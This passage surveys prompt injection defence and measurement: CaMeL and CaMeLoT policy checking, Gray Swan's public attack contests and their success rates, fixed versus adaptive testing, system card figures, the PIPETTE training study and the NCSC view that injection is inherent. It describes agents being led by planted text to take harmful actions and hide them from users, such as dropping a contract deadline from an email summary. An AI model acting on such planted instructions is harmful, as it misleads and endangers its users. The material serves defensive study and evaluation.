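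CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The strict email policy becomes

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send email} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

where **A** means "on every path through the program", **G** means "at every step" and the arrow means "implies". Replacing **G** with **F** gives "eventually", so the rule about tickets is

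$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{open ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve or escalate}))$$

CaMeLoT translates the program into a diagram of states and transitions, and labels each state with the tool it calls and where the arguments come from. Software called a model checker then searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of that path and rewrites the program.

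In Bob's case, the strict rule would reject the program before it opened the notes, because the address always comes from the quarantined model. The planner might then look Bob up in the user's contacts instead, if the operator treats these as trusted. The more permissive policy can be checked only while the program runs, because the document's permitted readers are unknown until the program has found it. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. It may reject some safe programs, because it assumes a loop may repeat any number of times.

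Nikolaou and colleagues tested rules about ordering with a simulated analyst who handles computer security alerts. They wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule, for example by cutting a computer off from the network without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only the origin of data caught one. The researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what the extension adds rather than how often ordinary plans go wrong.

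They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans from user requests. One user said there was no time for approval and asked the agent to isolate a computer immediately. CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans in this test, and CaMeL caught none. Such rules can therefore stop some careless requests by a legitimate user, which CaMeL's own guarantee doesn't cover.

### Reading the plan and the policy

A person can read a CaMeL program before it runs and see which tool calls the agent can make. The policies are readable too. In one AgentDojo policy, the agent may change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the call with the message "The password does not come from the user." But neither CaMeL nor its extensions make the two models easier to understand. The program does not show why the planner chose those steps or why the quarantined model returned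 a particular address.

The tags also record where each value came from. ContextCite has to estimate a passage's influence, whereas CaMeL's interpreter, as it runs the program, records that the address came from the notes. This record is less detailed than ContextCite's estimates because it doesn't show which sentence in the notes produced the address.

CaMeL's interpreter applies its policies whatever either model outputs, so a reader can tell from a policy what the agent can't do, provided the interpreter works correctly. An AGENTS.md file is just as easy to read, but a model may not follow it.

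Checking a plan written as a 213-line program with 40 branches would take most users longer than doing the task themselves. The planner may also write a different program for the same request next time, so a user who approved one plan would still need to check the next. Policies stay the same between requests, so an organisation can review them once, and again only when it changes them or adds a tool.

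## Public attack contests: how often agents' written rules are broken

An agent without an interpreter like CaMeL's depends on its model to follow written rules, even when someone is trying to make the model break them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, holds public contests with cash prizes to measure how often models break their rules under such attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents in 44 simulated scenarios without knowing which model ran each agent. In one scenario, a shopping agent had to refuse to buy a gun because it had information that its user was 14. Participants could attack through the chat or plant text in material that the agent would read. An AI judge scored the attacks, and human experts reviewed a decision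 if the participant appealed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest, apparently held in late 2025, in which attackers could only plant text in material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an attack might make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

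| | 2025 contest | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates don't mean that agents stayed equally vulnerable, because the models, scenarios and definition of success all changed. The 2025 paper itself gives an average rate of 12.7%, presumably because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each include many attempts. On that measure, attacks using planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks through direct chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. Every model broke its policy at least once in every scenario.

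In the successor contest, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but about half of those didn't count as successes because the reply didn't meet the contest's conditions. The 16% figure is more relevant to an operator who mainly wants to prevent the action.

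However, participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test replays attacks that someone wrote earlier. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack, as contest participants did. Fixed tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but they tend to overstate safety more over time because developers train newer models against the same kinds of attack.

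Gray Swan's benchmark consists of 4,700 attacks that succeeded in the 2025 contest. At first, most of the 19 models tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in 2026, failed in 0.1% of single attempts, and its failure rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The model is clearly better at resisting those attacks, but the score is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks invented since. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

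Adaptive attackers find weaknesses that such tests miss. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks with 7,826 harmful requests and found a similar pattern. The two Claude models stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

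A fixed test can also exaggerate the danger if it contains only attacks that have already worked on some model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the contest.

Adaptive tests are also limited, because their results depend on the attacker. If nobody breaks an agent, it may be secure, or the testers may have lacked skill or time. A few skilled participants probably had a large influence on the successor contest. Gray Swan addresses this by repeating the contest with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August.

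### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
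| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent's average failure rate is 1% because it always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the rest. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would then be 1%, not the 63% expected if attempts were independent.

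Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show a milder form of this. In a test on a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have reached 79%. Attacks evidently succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and failed in all 200 in others.

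Attackers can often reuse an attack that has worked once. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. This matters especially for planted text, because thousands of agents may read the same web page, and if many of them run on the same model, they are likely to fail together.

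The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants still had working attacks when the contest ended, even against the strongest models.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

The 2025 paper found little connection between a model's resistance to attack and its size, general ability or time spent reasoning. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. In the successor, more capable models had slightly lower attack rates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and a sample of only 13 models could easily miss a moderate one.

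The pattern was clearer among Anthropic's models, where the attack rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which come from different companies, scored similarly on a hard science test but had attack rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's raw ability.

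Newer models resist attacks much better. On the replayed attacks, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen because they had beaten the older one. But those made up at most 14% of the set, so they can't explain the whole 29-point gap.

Recent models also resisted attacks better in tests by other researchers, though attacks succeeded more often than in the contest. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in compliance documents, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o and more than 83% against three small open models. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% across several model families when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% with simpler automatic checks.

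### Figures in the companies' system cards

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The figures below for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Those for Google's models come from Dziemian and colleagues rather than a system card, and are for older models.

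| Model | Attack success | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | At least one success in 15 attempts, Gray Swan's test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 129 browser scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | At least one success in 15 attempts, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Each query, OpenAI's automated attacker |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | Each replayed attack that had beaten some model |
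| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Each attempt in the live contest |

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% in this table is a far better result than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, because Astra's figure is the chance that at least one of 15 proven attacks works, while Gemini's is the chance that a single new attempt works.

The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and Astra may not be comparable. Both allow 15 attempts, but Gray Swan keeps adding attacks from new contests, so the two companies may have used different sets. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, and safeguards can change the result considerably. With them, Opus 4.6's attack success rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

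The type of task matters even more. The same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a single attack success rate for "prompt injection" can obscure a range from zero to more than three quarters.

OpenAI's 0.21% figure warrants the most caution because it comes from tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so Astra had already been trained on similar attacks. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. Astra's sister model GPT-6 Sol did less well on indirect injections, resisting 97.13% of them (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

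Even the Gray Swan figure for Astra comes from a fixed test that replays attacks people wrote against earlier models. The attacks are recent, which makes the test more useful, but nobody revised them in response to Astra. Both companies have released newer models since these cards came out, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November.

### The study behind a November headline

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrower claim than the one in a news report about it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

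He et al. compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, with one fixed attack and two adaptive attacks that could make about 250 attempts per task.

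They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
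| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 |

The PISmith version did worse in three of the four cases, but only the first gap is large. With 40 tasks, a gap that size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those results are little evidence about the effect of having more attacks.

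The experiment also compares two copies of Qwen3-4B, each trained on a different collection of attacks, but doesn't compare either with the untrained model. Zorz notes that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained model on them. Both trained copies were therefore almost certainly harder to hijack than the original.

He et al. suspect that PISmith mostly reworded the same few strategies. To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and combined the descriptions into a catalogue of strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the catalogue explained attacks it had not covered. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two updates.

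The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new strategies, and its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Agents trained with PIPETTE failed on at most 10% of the 40 tasks under adaptive attack. However, PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so the greater variety of strategies may not fully explain the low failure rate.

A low hijack rate can also mean that an agent has become less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15.46% of harmless tasks, down from 40.21%. With PIPETTE, however, Qwen3-4B completed slightly more harmless tasks than before.

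OpenAI's results suggest that large-scale training against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, can help a model resist human attacks. Astra, which was trained this way, had a failure rate of 8.5% on Gray Swan's human attacks, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may explain only part of the improvement.

### Whether the weakness is inherent

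Some security specialists argue that training can't eliminate prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this argument for the centre in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the visitor can add commands to it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they receive instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, and neither training nor labels guarantee that a model won't treat data as instructions.

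David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection has been fixed. OpenAI made a similar admission that month, according to The Decoder.

The argument shows that training a model can't guarantee that attacks will fail, but it doesn't set a lower limit on how often they succeed. It also applies only to the model, not to the system around it. CaMeL, for example, never shows untrusted text to the planner. Many systems are useful without being perfectly secure, so in practice the remaining risk only has to be acceptable.

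If the library's assistant reads 200 emails a day and one in a hundred contains an injection, it faces 730 attacks a year. About four would succeed at a success rate of 0.5%, and about 62 at 8.5%. Four successes a year are a nuisance if the assistant can only draft replies for staff to check, but may be too many if it can delete members' accounts. Limiting its permissions reduces the harm from each success, whatever the rate.

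Following the same reasoning, David C recommends that software outside the model restrict what the model can do, and that a model reading a stranger's text have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use of a language model.

Meta's "rule of two", a simpler guideline, allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session without human approval: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of these properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

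Monitoring can limit the number of attempts. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of one. An operator who notices after 15 attempts faces a much smaller risk than one who allows 200. But if the agent is a commercial product, attackers can buy a copy and practise on it, and the operator may see only the attempt that works.
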